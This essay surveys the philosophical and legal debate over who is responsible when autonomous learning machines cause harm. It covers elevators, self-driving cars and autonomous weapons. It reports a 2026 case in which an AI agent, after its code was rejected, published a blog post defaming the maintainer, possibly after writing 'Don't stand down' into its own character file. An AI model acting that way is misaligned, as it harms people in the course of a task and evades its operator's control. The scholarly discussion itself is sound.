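# The responsibility gap: who answers for what autonomous learning machines do

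## The argument that no one is responsible for a learning machine

The responsibility gap is said to arise when a learning machine does harm for which someone ought to be responsible, but no one fairly can be, including the maker, the user and the machine itself. Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used it to argue against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2015, Human Rights Watch made it part of a legal argument for banning such weapons. The debate has since spread to self-driving cars, medical software and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no supervision.

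In February 2026 one such agent, using an account named crabby-rathbun, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In the middle of the month the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh printed the operator's account in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, then mostly left it alone apart from messages of five to ten words. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published.

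A plain text file set the agent's character. It contained the line "Don't stand down" and text inviting the agent to update the file as it went along. The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the operator wrote it, this is a fairly ordinary case of carelessness. If the agent wrote it, no person chose the rule that the agent acted on, although the operator left the file open to editing and kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. If the agent did act without direction, he suspects that the operator started the file with some lines and the agent added others.

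### Control, knowledge and three kinds of responsibility

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person could have acted otherwise and so affected what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out, a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may not be to blame if he had no reason to expect one.

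The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, but most philosophers would reject this excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread. They disagree about how much he must foresee to be responsible. Some require him to believe that an event of exactly this kind might follow, while others require only that he believe someone might be harmed.

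Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for responsibility, but some treat knowledge as part of control, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Matthias does too, holding that a person has control only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. He sets aside whether anyone is free in a deterministic world, because societies have to assign responsibility either way.

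"Responsibility" can mean culpability, answerability or liability. Culpability means deserving blame or punishment for a wrong done without justification or excuse. Answerability means that others can properly ask someone to explain and respond for what happened, whether or not they then blame that person. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, read Matthias's gap as a gap in culpability, which seems right for most of what he says. But Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, and separates them only where he thinks he must. This is a problem because a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone deserves blame, so showing that no one deserves blame does not show that no one has to pay.

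### Matthias and the elevator

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. People hold the operator responsible for the results of using a machine as long as it works the way its manufacturer specified, and they hold the manufacturer responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual marks the boundary between their responsibilities. By describing how the machine will behave under given conditions, it transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, who can then use the machine predictably and who accepts responsibility by switching it on. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows how a candle works, so a man who burns down his house while using one properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode in normal use.

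Matthias argues that people become less responsible for a machine as they lose control over it. He imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. No one is to blame, and society absorbs the loss, as it absorbs other losses through taxes and insurance. In a second version, the vehicle has a program that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and steers by comparing new pictures with old ones. This vehicle also falls into a hole, but the technician gave no command that led it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on data it had collected after landing.

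No one was to blame for the loss in the sandstorm either, so it is fair to ask what the machine's learning adds. Matthias himself lists "nobody" among the traditional answers for accidents without fault. He says that such cases are multiplying, and that the harmful behaviour belongs to the machine, not to its designer or operator. That makes "accident" an awkward word for these cases, but it does not quite establish that some person ought to have been responsible. The concept of a responsibility gap is also still in dispute. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and would split it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

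The gap also differs from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a harm that no one can say who was responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, so the difficulty is dividing the blame among them, whereas in Matthias's cases everyone may have done their job well.

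Much of his paper describes how programmers lost control, one technique at a time. A programmer who writes code line by line controls every detail of what the machine does, and any errors are the programmer's own, which others can find and fix. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network has no rules to read. Training adjusts a large table of numerical weights until the outputs are right, and after that the trainer can only test the network and observe its behavior.

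Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, also removes the distinction between training and use. Because the machine changes its own rules while it works, test results go out of date. The maker also has to permit mistakes in advance, because the machine learns by trial and error. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, puts a layer of machine-written code between the programmer and the product. The last type in Matthias's sequence is the autonomous agent, which acts out of its maker's sight, so news of a fault may arrive too late for anyone to intervene. Control passes partly to the machine and partly to the people and situations it learns from.

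The Shambaugh case does not fit neatly on this ladder. The operator could have read the character file at any time, much as one reads the rules of an expert system, but the file did not show what a neural network would do with an instruction like "Don't stand down". There may also be a further rung. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that people hold the operator responsible when a car works to specification, but that this approach fails where an agent has no operator. The owner may have died while the agent keeps running, or shell companies may hide whoever controls it.

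Matthias thinks human supervision of these machines is often impossible or too expensive. A navigation computer has information that the driver lacks. A controller for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building handles too many variables too fast for anyone to follow. He also describes software that recognises lung cancer cells in microscope images, built for places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm every diagnosis would make the software pointless, because a place that could supply one would not need it. Matthias says society will not give such machines up, since simple, verifiable programs cannot handle traffic control or automated diagnosis, and most citizens would not accept leaving those tasks undone. He offers little support for this prediction about what people will tolerate, but the argument depends on it, because otherwise society could avoid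 the problem by not using the machines.

The elevator is probably Matthias's most useful example, because the stakes are low. The elevator software in an office tower learns traffic patterns. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the software learns to keep idle cars there, and it has to adapt again when the conference ends. Suppose it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but that proof does not cover how long one passenger waits on a given day. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this outcome, because the manufacturer could neither predict nor avert it.

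The manufacturer could have predicted it statistically, of course. Matthias deals with that in a footnote: even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance, this is no guarantee against errors, and so no useful answer to the question of responsibility. That is rather quick. Take his percentage and, purely as an illustration, a maker who sells 1,000 elevators:

- 1,000 × 0.97 = 970 elevators perform within the expected band;
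- 1,000 − 970 = 30 do not.

Before selling a single one, the maker knows that about 30 will fall short. The maker does not know which, or when, or who will be standing at the door. (Falling short need not mean stranding anyone, and an elevator with an excellent average could still strand somebody once, so the 30 are only a stand-in for the failures that matter.)

The maker might answer for having created the risk, for the executive's lost half hour, or for neither. Matthias rules out the half hour in a footnote. But the knowledge condition does not obviously require knowing which elevator will fail. Even the stricter philosophers in the treadmill debate require only a belief that an event of this kind might occur, and a maker with the failure figures has that belief. The maker also had control in a sense, since it could have declined to sell the elevators, but it could not have sold 1,000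 learning elevators and prevented this particular failure.

The more plausible answer is that the maker answers for the risk, and that whether the maker is to blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking and what precautions the maker took. The law already tends to follow this approach. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) restates Matthias's problem for today's agents and notes that legal responsibility for machine failures depends on foreseeability and on precautions against foreseeable risks. A careful maker might then owe the executive an explanation, and perhaps money, without deserving blame.

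Matthias himself allows, in another footnote, that the maker might be responsible for selling elevators of this type if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers, though he adds that there might have been no safer system to choose. Of the cancer software, he says that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. This leaves a narrower gap than his abstract suggests, covering the particular failures of a machine whose maker built it well and warned buyers honestly. His conclusion fits this narrower gap, since he proposes no ban and asks for a way to address the gap "in moral practice and legislation", so that people do not bear responsibility for actions they could not sufficiently control.

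### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

Sparrow reaches a much stricter conclusion: armies should not use such machines at all. He was writing when the US Army hoped to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, and the US Air Force was developing a munition that would search 33 square miles for targets and select one of three warhead settings by itself. His argument is about future weapons that learn from experience and act for reasons, which depend on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values. Weapons that merely find their own way to a target trouble him no more than other long-range weapons do.

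He imagines an aircraft of this sort bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine knew the full situation and acted for reasons, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or the bombing would frighten other soldiers who were watching. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and he asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

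The question matters because, Sparrow holds, no one can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues partly from respect, since killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argues from consequences, since armies cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible. His test is whether the nature of a weapon makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for its victims, so he allows that no one may be responsible for some accidental deaths, which happen in any war. He thinks anti-personnel mines already fail this test.

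Sparrow agrees that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects militaries to drop the requirement, because combat is speeding up, enemies will jam the radio links, and a force that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. Even with the requirement, some of the problem would remain, since a pilot who fires because the computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is relying on a judgement that no person made.

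Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmer, the most obvious candidate, only if the programmer was negligent, and the programmer may not have been. If the makers told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it out anyway takes on the responsibility. A weapon that learns will also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

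Armies already hold commanding officers responsible for shells that land off target, because the officers accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike an inaccurate gun, is supposed to choose its own targets, and that the officer's orders influence the choice but don't determine it. He argues that past some degree of autonomy, it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible for what the machine chose.

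Sparrow doubts that the machine itself could be held responsible. To hold someone morally responsible, he says, is to consider it appropriate to praise or blame them, and therefore to reward or punish them. One could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he doubts that any of this would be punishment, because on the most plausible theories punishment has to make its object suffer. He grants that a theory of punishment as rehabilitation might not require this. The suffering must also be of a kind that moves people. No grieving relative would be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears lacked oil. If the robot later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A machine that met this standard would be a full moral person, and its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Sparrow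 believes that machines will never meet this standard, though he does not argue the point in this paper.

So the weapon is too autonomous for anyone else to be responsible for what it does, but not enough of a moral agent to be responsible itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this combination is possible. Children make real decisions, and the officers who send them into battle do not fully control them. Yet the children don't grasp the full moral meaning of what they do, so it is not appropriate to punish them. An army of children unsettles Sparrow because its soldiers are intelligent actors without moral responsibility, not because they are unreliable. A child assassin might be a surer way of killing one particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to stay in the same position as child soldiers for the foreseeable future. An army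 could still decide to hold the commanding officer responsible every time, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to its potential victims or to the officer.

Sparrow's argument is weakest in the passage about the officer, as he more or less acknowledges. He concedes that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that no one can reliably predict its behaviour, the comparison with artillery might hold, and the officer would be responsible. His argument therefore depends on some further sense in which the machine *could* attack a target other than the intended one. He says that the nature and significance of this "could" "must remain somewhat mysterious", because free will is too large a topic for the paper. The comparison with children does not solve this problem, because hardly anyone doubts that a child chooses, whereas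 he still needs to show that a weapon chooses in a sense that would relieve the officer of responsibility.

Sparrow's concession that unpredictability alone might not excuse the officer also weakens Matthias's argument, which excuses the elevator maker solely because no one could predict or control the particular failure. Officers cannot predict which shell will go astray either, yet they answer for it. If that is fair, it is hard to see why the maker of 1,000 elevators should not answer for the 30. The concession is also inconsistent with Sparrow's own reason for excusing the programmer, which is that the programmer could "neither control nor predict" the outcome.

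## Philosophical replies: who could be responsible after all

### The officer who sends the weapon out

Sparrow's concession about artillery makes the officer the most obvious candidate for responsibility. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, agrees with Sparrow that responsibility requires control but argues that the officer has enough of it. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

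- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time passes this test easily. In Sparrow's harder case, the officer orders the aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Given the same order in a similar situation, the aircraft might have bombed something else, or nothing, so the officer did not control whether these soldiers died. But she did control a broader outcome, in which the aircraft goes out and bombs some targets or none, because without her order it would have stayed on the ground. Himmelreich concludes that she controlled the risk and has to answer for taking it, though not for this bombing as such.

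This broader outcome includes flights on which the aircraft bombs nothing, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether the aircraft takes off, and Sparrow never denied that the officer controls that. Himmelreich needs to show that sending the aircraft is enough to make the officer responsible, and he relies on two examples. In the first, a killer runs a machine that kills one of two victims at random. He controls only that one or the other dies, and no one would excuse him for that. In the second, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander resembles the officer more than the killer does, since the killer means to kill and someone is certain to die. But she only has to explain her decision, and deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich accepts this limit and leaves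 open when an officer would also be to blame. The relatives of the dead soldiers could therefore question the officer but might have no one to put on trial.

The officer's responsibility may also depend on what the officer could have known. Himmelreich's main example is a drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, whereas Sparrow's aircraft attacks such soldiers deliberately. Himmelreich thinks this difference doesn't matter, because anyone can foresee that a weapon might go wrong, whatever the reason, and armies test weapons and tell officers how often they fail. His argument is more convincing for mistakes than for crimes, because tests can measure how often a drone confuses a truck with a tank, but probably not how often it would kill prisoners to avoid the trouble of holding them. An officer might have an excuse the first time this happened, but could hardly call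 it unforeseeable the second time.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give a child a weapon that takes technical and moral competence to use, or to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. They say the same about giving weapons to machines that are almost, but not quite, moral agents. But a learner who passes the driving test becomes responsible for her own driving, whereas a weapon that passes its tests still cannot be responsible, even though the army is no longer obviously negligent.

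Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept almost all of Sparrow's argument, including that neither the programmer nor the machine can fairly take the blame. They propose that a president or general accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, as a condition of holding office. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to a ship captain's responsibility for her officers. They think informed consent distinguishes it from scapegoating. They do not endorse the weapons, and they think no one should deploy them if no one is willing to accept this responsibility.

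Volunteering probably makes it fair to punish the general, or at least takes away her grounds for complaint. Whether it also makes her deserve blame is less clear. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, but the guarantor hasn't defaulted. Kiener (2024), who had earlier defended a similar proposal, writes in *AI and Responsibility* that the strongest objection to it is that no one can create responsibility merely by declaring it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that someone can deserve blame without having caused the act. But a general who has reason to distrust the weapon she signs for is reckless even without the signature, and one who has good reason to trust it does nothing wrong by signing. The signature determines who will pay or resign but doesn't change anyone's culpability. It could still be useful, because a general who expects punishment will want to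 see the test results.

### Gaps that people might accept

Simpson and Müller accept that one gap would remain, because a well-made weapon may sometimes kill the wrong people without anyone deserving blame. They argue that people already live with such gaps. An engineer might design a bridge to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the builder used too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, no one is to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such rain would have done more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

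For a weapon, the tolerance level would specify how often it may attack people it should not, for example one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Governments would have to regulate the weapons, engineers build them to the required level, and commanders use them within their limits. If they all did so, some innocent people would still die, and no one would be to blame.

Those people never agreed to the risk, of course, and Simpson and Müller do not think it is enough for the weapon to save lives overall. They borrow figures from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everyone, and about 20 die. Another lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million:

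19,000,000 × 1/19,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11 expected deaths.

The second policy saves more lives, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the benefit of the others. Simpson and Müller reject such trades. They require the weapon to put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and at as little risk as technology allows. Then the attacking army's soldiers may gain the most, but the civilians gain too. Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to qualify, most easily under water or in air combat, where there are few civilians.

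Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers know what due care means for a bridge, but no one has settled what it means for a system whose behaviour is hard to predict and depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together. They also worry that a standard of technological feasibility would leave the decision to engineers, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define reasonable care in medicine. The worry about engineers is a little unfair, because Simpson and Müller treat the tolerance level as partly a moral judgement and want governments to regulate it. The objection about due care is stronger, particularly for machines that keep learning. An inspector can approve a bridge and come back in a few years, but a weapon that keeps learning changes somewhat after it passes its test. A regulator could forbid learning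 after approval, which would make the comparison with bridges more convincing.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that people should welcome some gaps around tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she failed the other. People cope by pretending there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by taking responsibility and living with the guilt. Passing it to another person often just moves the distress. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher thinks giving it the decision can spare everyone, as long as no one traces responsibility back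 to the people who handed it over.

The drawbacks are considerable, and Danaher admits several of them. People who stop making hard decisions may lose the ability to make them. Companies may use machines as an excuse, as Facebook did when it pointed to the complexity of its algorithms after its advertising system facilitated antisemitic ads. He wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice really is tragic, and he wants insurance funds to compensate those who suffer unexpected harm. He also sees some advantage in opaque systems that hide how they traded one value against another. This is probably the hardest part to accept, because the family of the patient who died could not find out why.

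Danaher considers the philosopher Di Nucci's objection that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are just as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies, among other things, that perhaps no one should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice. But if no one should be responsible, there is no responsibility gap to welcome, and the machine has only relieved the managers of guilt they didn't deserve. The argument also covers few of the disputed cases. For example, it doesn't cover the decision whether to bomb soldiers who are surrendering, because that is not a tragic choice.

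### Answering for harm without being at fault

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, either people can trace the harm to a human, who is then responsible, or they can't, in which case it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. The second half does not seem to follow, because a demand can be reasonable even when no one can meet it. Workers can reasonably demand the wages a bankrupt company owes them, for example. Himmelreich gives a reason to think the demand is reasonable here too, which is that a human who had done what the machine did would be responsible. He admits that, by this test, there is also a gap whenever an animal does harm, and this makes him doubt that gaps are a problem in themselves.

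Tigard also describes responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technologies, and according to Danaher he thinks some machines may bear some kinds of it. Himmelreich, drawing on the philosopher David Shoemaker, distinguishes one kind, answerability, from two others, attributability and accountability. Attributability concerns what an act reveals about someone's character or commitments. Accountability concerns how much regard the person showed for others, and it is what makes resentment and blame appropriate.

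A machine might qualify for attributability and answerability in a limited way. People could call a weapon trigger-happy and withdraw it, and a weapon that logged its reasons could report them. Neither would require the machine to feel anything. Sparrow's requirement that punishment involve suffering applies to accountability. Champagne and Tonkens defend it by pointing out that someone about to be whipped is given a mouth guard, not an anaesthetic. They add that fining a company works only because the people behind it lose money. If they are right, a machine can be responsible in some sense, but there will still be no one to blame.

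Kiener instead looks for responsible humans, and finds too many. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and carry on with his day. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if it is only that he was careful and could not have stopped in time. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It differs from strict liability because the driver can still escape blame by showing that he took care.

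He supports the idea with an observation by the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has reason to take his children to the beach today and fails to, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. In the same way, a driver who has failed to keep a pedestrian safe should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

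Suppose Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors detect clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. So must any testers, regulators, interface designers and executives who contributed. Each is answerable for the whole crash, however many others are too.

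Shoemaker rejects this view even for the lorry driver, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. One could agree with Shoemaker and still think the driver should talk to the parents out of decency. Kiener says his argument is not conclusive, but he challenges his critics to explain why anyone would need further blame if people answered for harms properly and inquiries still blamed those they found at fault. This challenge works well for a car crash but is less persuasive for the killing of prisoners, where a series of officers and engineers explaining that they had all been careful might only make the relatives angrier.

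Kiener replaces the gap with a dilemma. So many people are answerable that no one could call them all to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. His own paper suggests the dilemma is less serious than it sounds. He says it may be appropriate to start with those who contributed most, although philosophers disagree about how to measure a contribution. He also suggests that someone who volunteers gives others permission to hold her answerable, so choosing her is no longer arbitrary. This makes better sense of the general who signs a blank check. She is already one of the many people who must answer, so she is agreeing to go first rather than creating responsibility out of nothing.

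### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on culpability. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, any of which can also arise without a learning machine.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
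| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her conduct to another person | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis, because she relied on software she cannot explain |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | Private contractors cannot or will not say why their software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A technology manager sincerely believes that limiting her product's harmful effects is not her job |

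They sort other writers into fatalists, deflationists and solutionists. Fatalists, among whom they count Matthias and Sparrow, treat the gap as new and impossible to close. Deflationists such as Simpson and Müller regard it as neither new nor a problem. Solutionists expect a technical or legal fix to be enough. One technical fix is AI that can explain its decisions, but experts may be able to explain afterwards a decision that no one could have predicted. New liability rules may secure compensation, but a rich company can just pay, and the rules do not cover risky conduct that has caused no provable harm. "Fatalist" seems a poor description of Matthias, who asked for new moral and legal rules to deal with the problem.

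Their remedy is meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use an account that Santoni de Sio published with van den Hoven in 2018, which sets two conditions on the whole system of machines, people and organisations:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use understands what it can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and is able to live up to that role.

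Neither condition requires someone to watch the machine constantly. A driverless car in its own lane with readable signs might meet both, while a robot on a present-day battlefield probably would not. The tracing condition is not met if, for example, a car company's managers know how to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, and the drivers have the motivation but lack the skill.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracking to a crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The operator on board could have intervened. But the danger also came from Uber's decision to test unfinished software on public roads, and from the state's wish to attract technology companies. They think that, at first sight, Uber and the state deserve some of the blame and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

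The car, however, responded quite well to Uber's reasons but not to the pedestrian's interest in staying alive. No one can apply the tracking condition without first deciding whose reasons count and how much, which is a large part of what the argument is about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticize Simpson and Müller for restating the problem instead of solving it, but their own proposal partly does the same. Tracing is more useful in practice because an army or company can check it before deploying a system. If it can't find a person who understands the system and can answer for it, it should leave the system switched off.

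They also go further than Himmelreich on blame. They hold that if a weapon unlawfully kills civilians, a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable, as well as answerable, for deploying it when she knew it was unpredictable. Even so, they accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, so their position is closer to the deflationists' than the two labels imply.

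### Older disputes about blame

Much of this disagreement has little to do with machines. Himmelreich shows this with three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The officer did not control whether these particular soldiers died.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The officer is responsible for their deaths.

Philosophers had already found reasons to reject each of these claims. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a weaker definition of control, on which the officer seems to have controlled the deaths. Believers in moral luck reject the second claim because they hold that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. If two officers sent out identical weapons and only one weapon killed prisoners, these philosophers would probably judge the officers differently. Others reject the second claim because they think responsibility can carry over from an earlier choice, as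 when a drunk driver could not have braked in time but could have left the car at home. Some philosophers reject the third claim because they hold people responsible only for their intentions and attitudes. Himmelreich also rejects it, for different reasons, and holds the officer responsible for the risk.

A reader's view of the drunk driver will therefore predict fairly well what she thinks about the officer. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, AI mainly adds opacity. Companies and government departments did harm for which no one clearly deserved blame long before learning machines existed. But an investigator could at least question the staff and read the files, whereas the weights of a neural network are much harder to interpret.

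## Legal analysis: who could be tried or sued over an autonomous weapon

An officer may be morally responsible for the risk she took, but a court needs an offence she committed or a rule that makes someone pay compensation. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concludes that courts would rarely find either after an autonomous weapon killed unlawfully.

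Human Rights Watch defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. The definition covers weapons that run with no human involvement and weapons whose human supervisor could override them in principle but supervises too little for that power to matter much. It excludes weapons whose operator can effectively review and veto each target.

### The machine and its operator

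A crime consists of an act and a guilty state of mind. A weapon could perform the act, for example by firing on soldiers who have surrendered, but Human Rights Watch argues that the weapon could not intend a crime because it is not a moral agent. International criminal courts also generally try only humans, and Human Rights Watch agrees with Sparrow that punishing a machine would be pointless.

On this account, the person who deploys the weapon is directly liable only if she meant to commit a crime with it. An officer who sends it to massacre villagers is as guilty as one who gives soldiers the same order. If she sends it on a lawful patrol and it unexpectedly attacks villagers, she is not directly liable. The same applies to programmers and manufacturers, who may know even less about the situations the weapon will meet. Even when someone did intend a crime, the operator and the programmers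 could blame each other, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove whose instructions led to the killings.

### Four obstacles to command responsibility

Command responsibility looks like a better fit, but Human Rights Watch gives four reasons why it would usually fail. The doctrine makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, if she had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know of the crime. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets much as a soldier does, so a court might treat it as a subordinate.

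First, there is no underlying crime. The commander is liable only if a subordinate committed every element of an offence, including the guilty mind, which a machine cannot do. This blocks every case, however careless the commander was. It is also probably the easiest obstacle for lawmakers to remove, since they could make commanders liable for failing to prevent acts that would be crimes if a human committed them.

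The second obstacle is knowledge. A commander has reason to know of a crime only if she has information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Without such information, she is not liable merely because she negligently failed to find out more. Human Rights Watch asks, without answering, whether an unlawful attack by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming, and whether mistaking a civilian for a fighter would warn them of other kinds of failure. One robot's unlawful attack should arguably put a commander on notice about other robots more readily than one soldier's crime would about other soldiers, because two copies of a program have more in common than two privates. However, copies that go on learning in different places may become less alike.

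A commander is not liable for crimes committed by soldiers or robots until some warning arrives. A soldier who commits a crime before then is still liable, but if a robot did the same, there would be no one to try. Human Rights Watch calls the time before a warning an "accountability-free period", in which a robot could repeat its criminal acts before any human had a duty to stop it.

Third, the commander must have been able to prevent or punish the crime. Punishing a robot makes no sense, so only prevention is left. But the weapon may act too fast for anyone to interrupt it, or it may have lost its radio link. Judges who know little about software may also hesitate to reject a commander's claim that no one could have foreseen the attack. The commander could have prevented the crime by not deploying the weapon, but Human Rights Watch argues in a footnote that refusing to deploy it when no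 crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That seems right if the commander has had no warning, but after a warning she could reasonably ground the weapon until someone finds the fault.

The last obstacle, a lack of effective control, overlaps heavily with this. The courts require a "material ability" to prevent or punish, not just formal authority over the weapon. If communications fail or the weapon malfunctions, the commander lacks that ability while the problem lasts.

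### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Victims might sue for money instead. Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States, whose legal system is unusually favorable to plaintiffs, and reasons that victims who fail there would probably fail elsewhere. The US government can be sued only if it consents. It has consented to many kinds of claim, but not to claims about policy choices, wartime combat or events in foreign countries. A lawsuit over an autonomous weapon could fall under all three exceptions.

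Military contractors share much of this immunity. A manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the manufacturer did not hide a danger it knew about. Contractors are also immune from claims that arise from combat. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the passengers' heirs could sue neither the government nor the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon.

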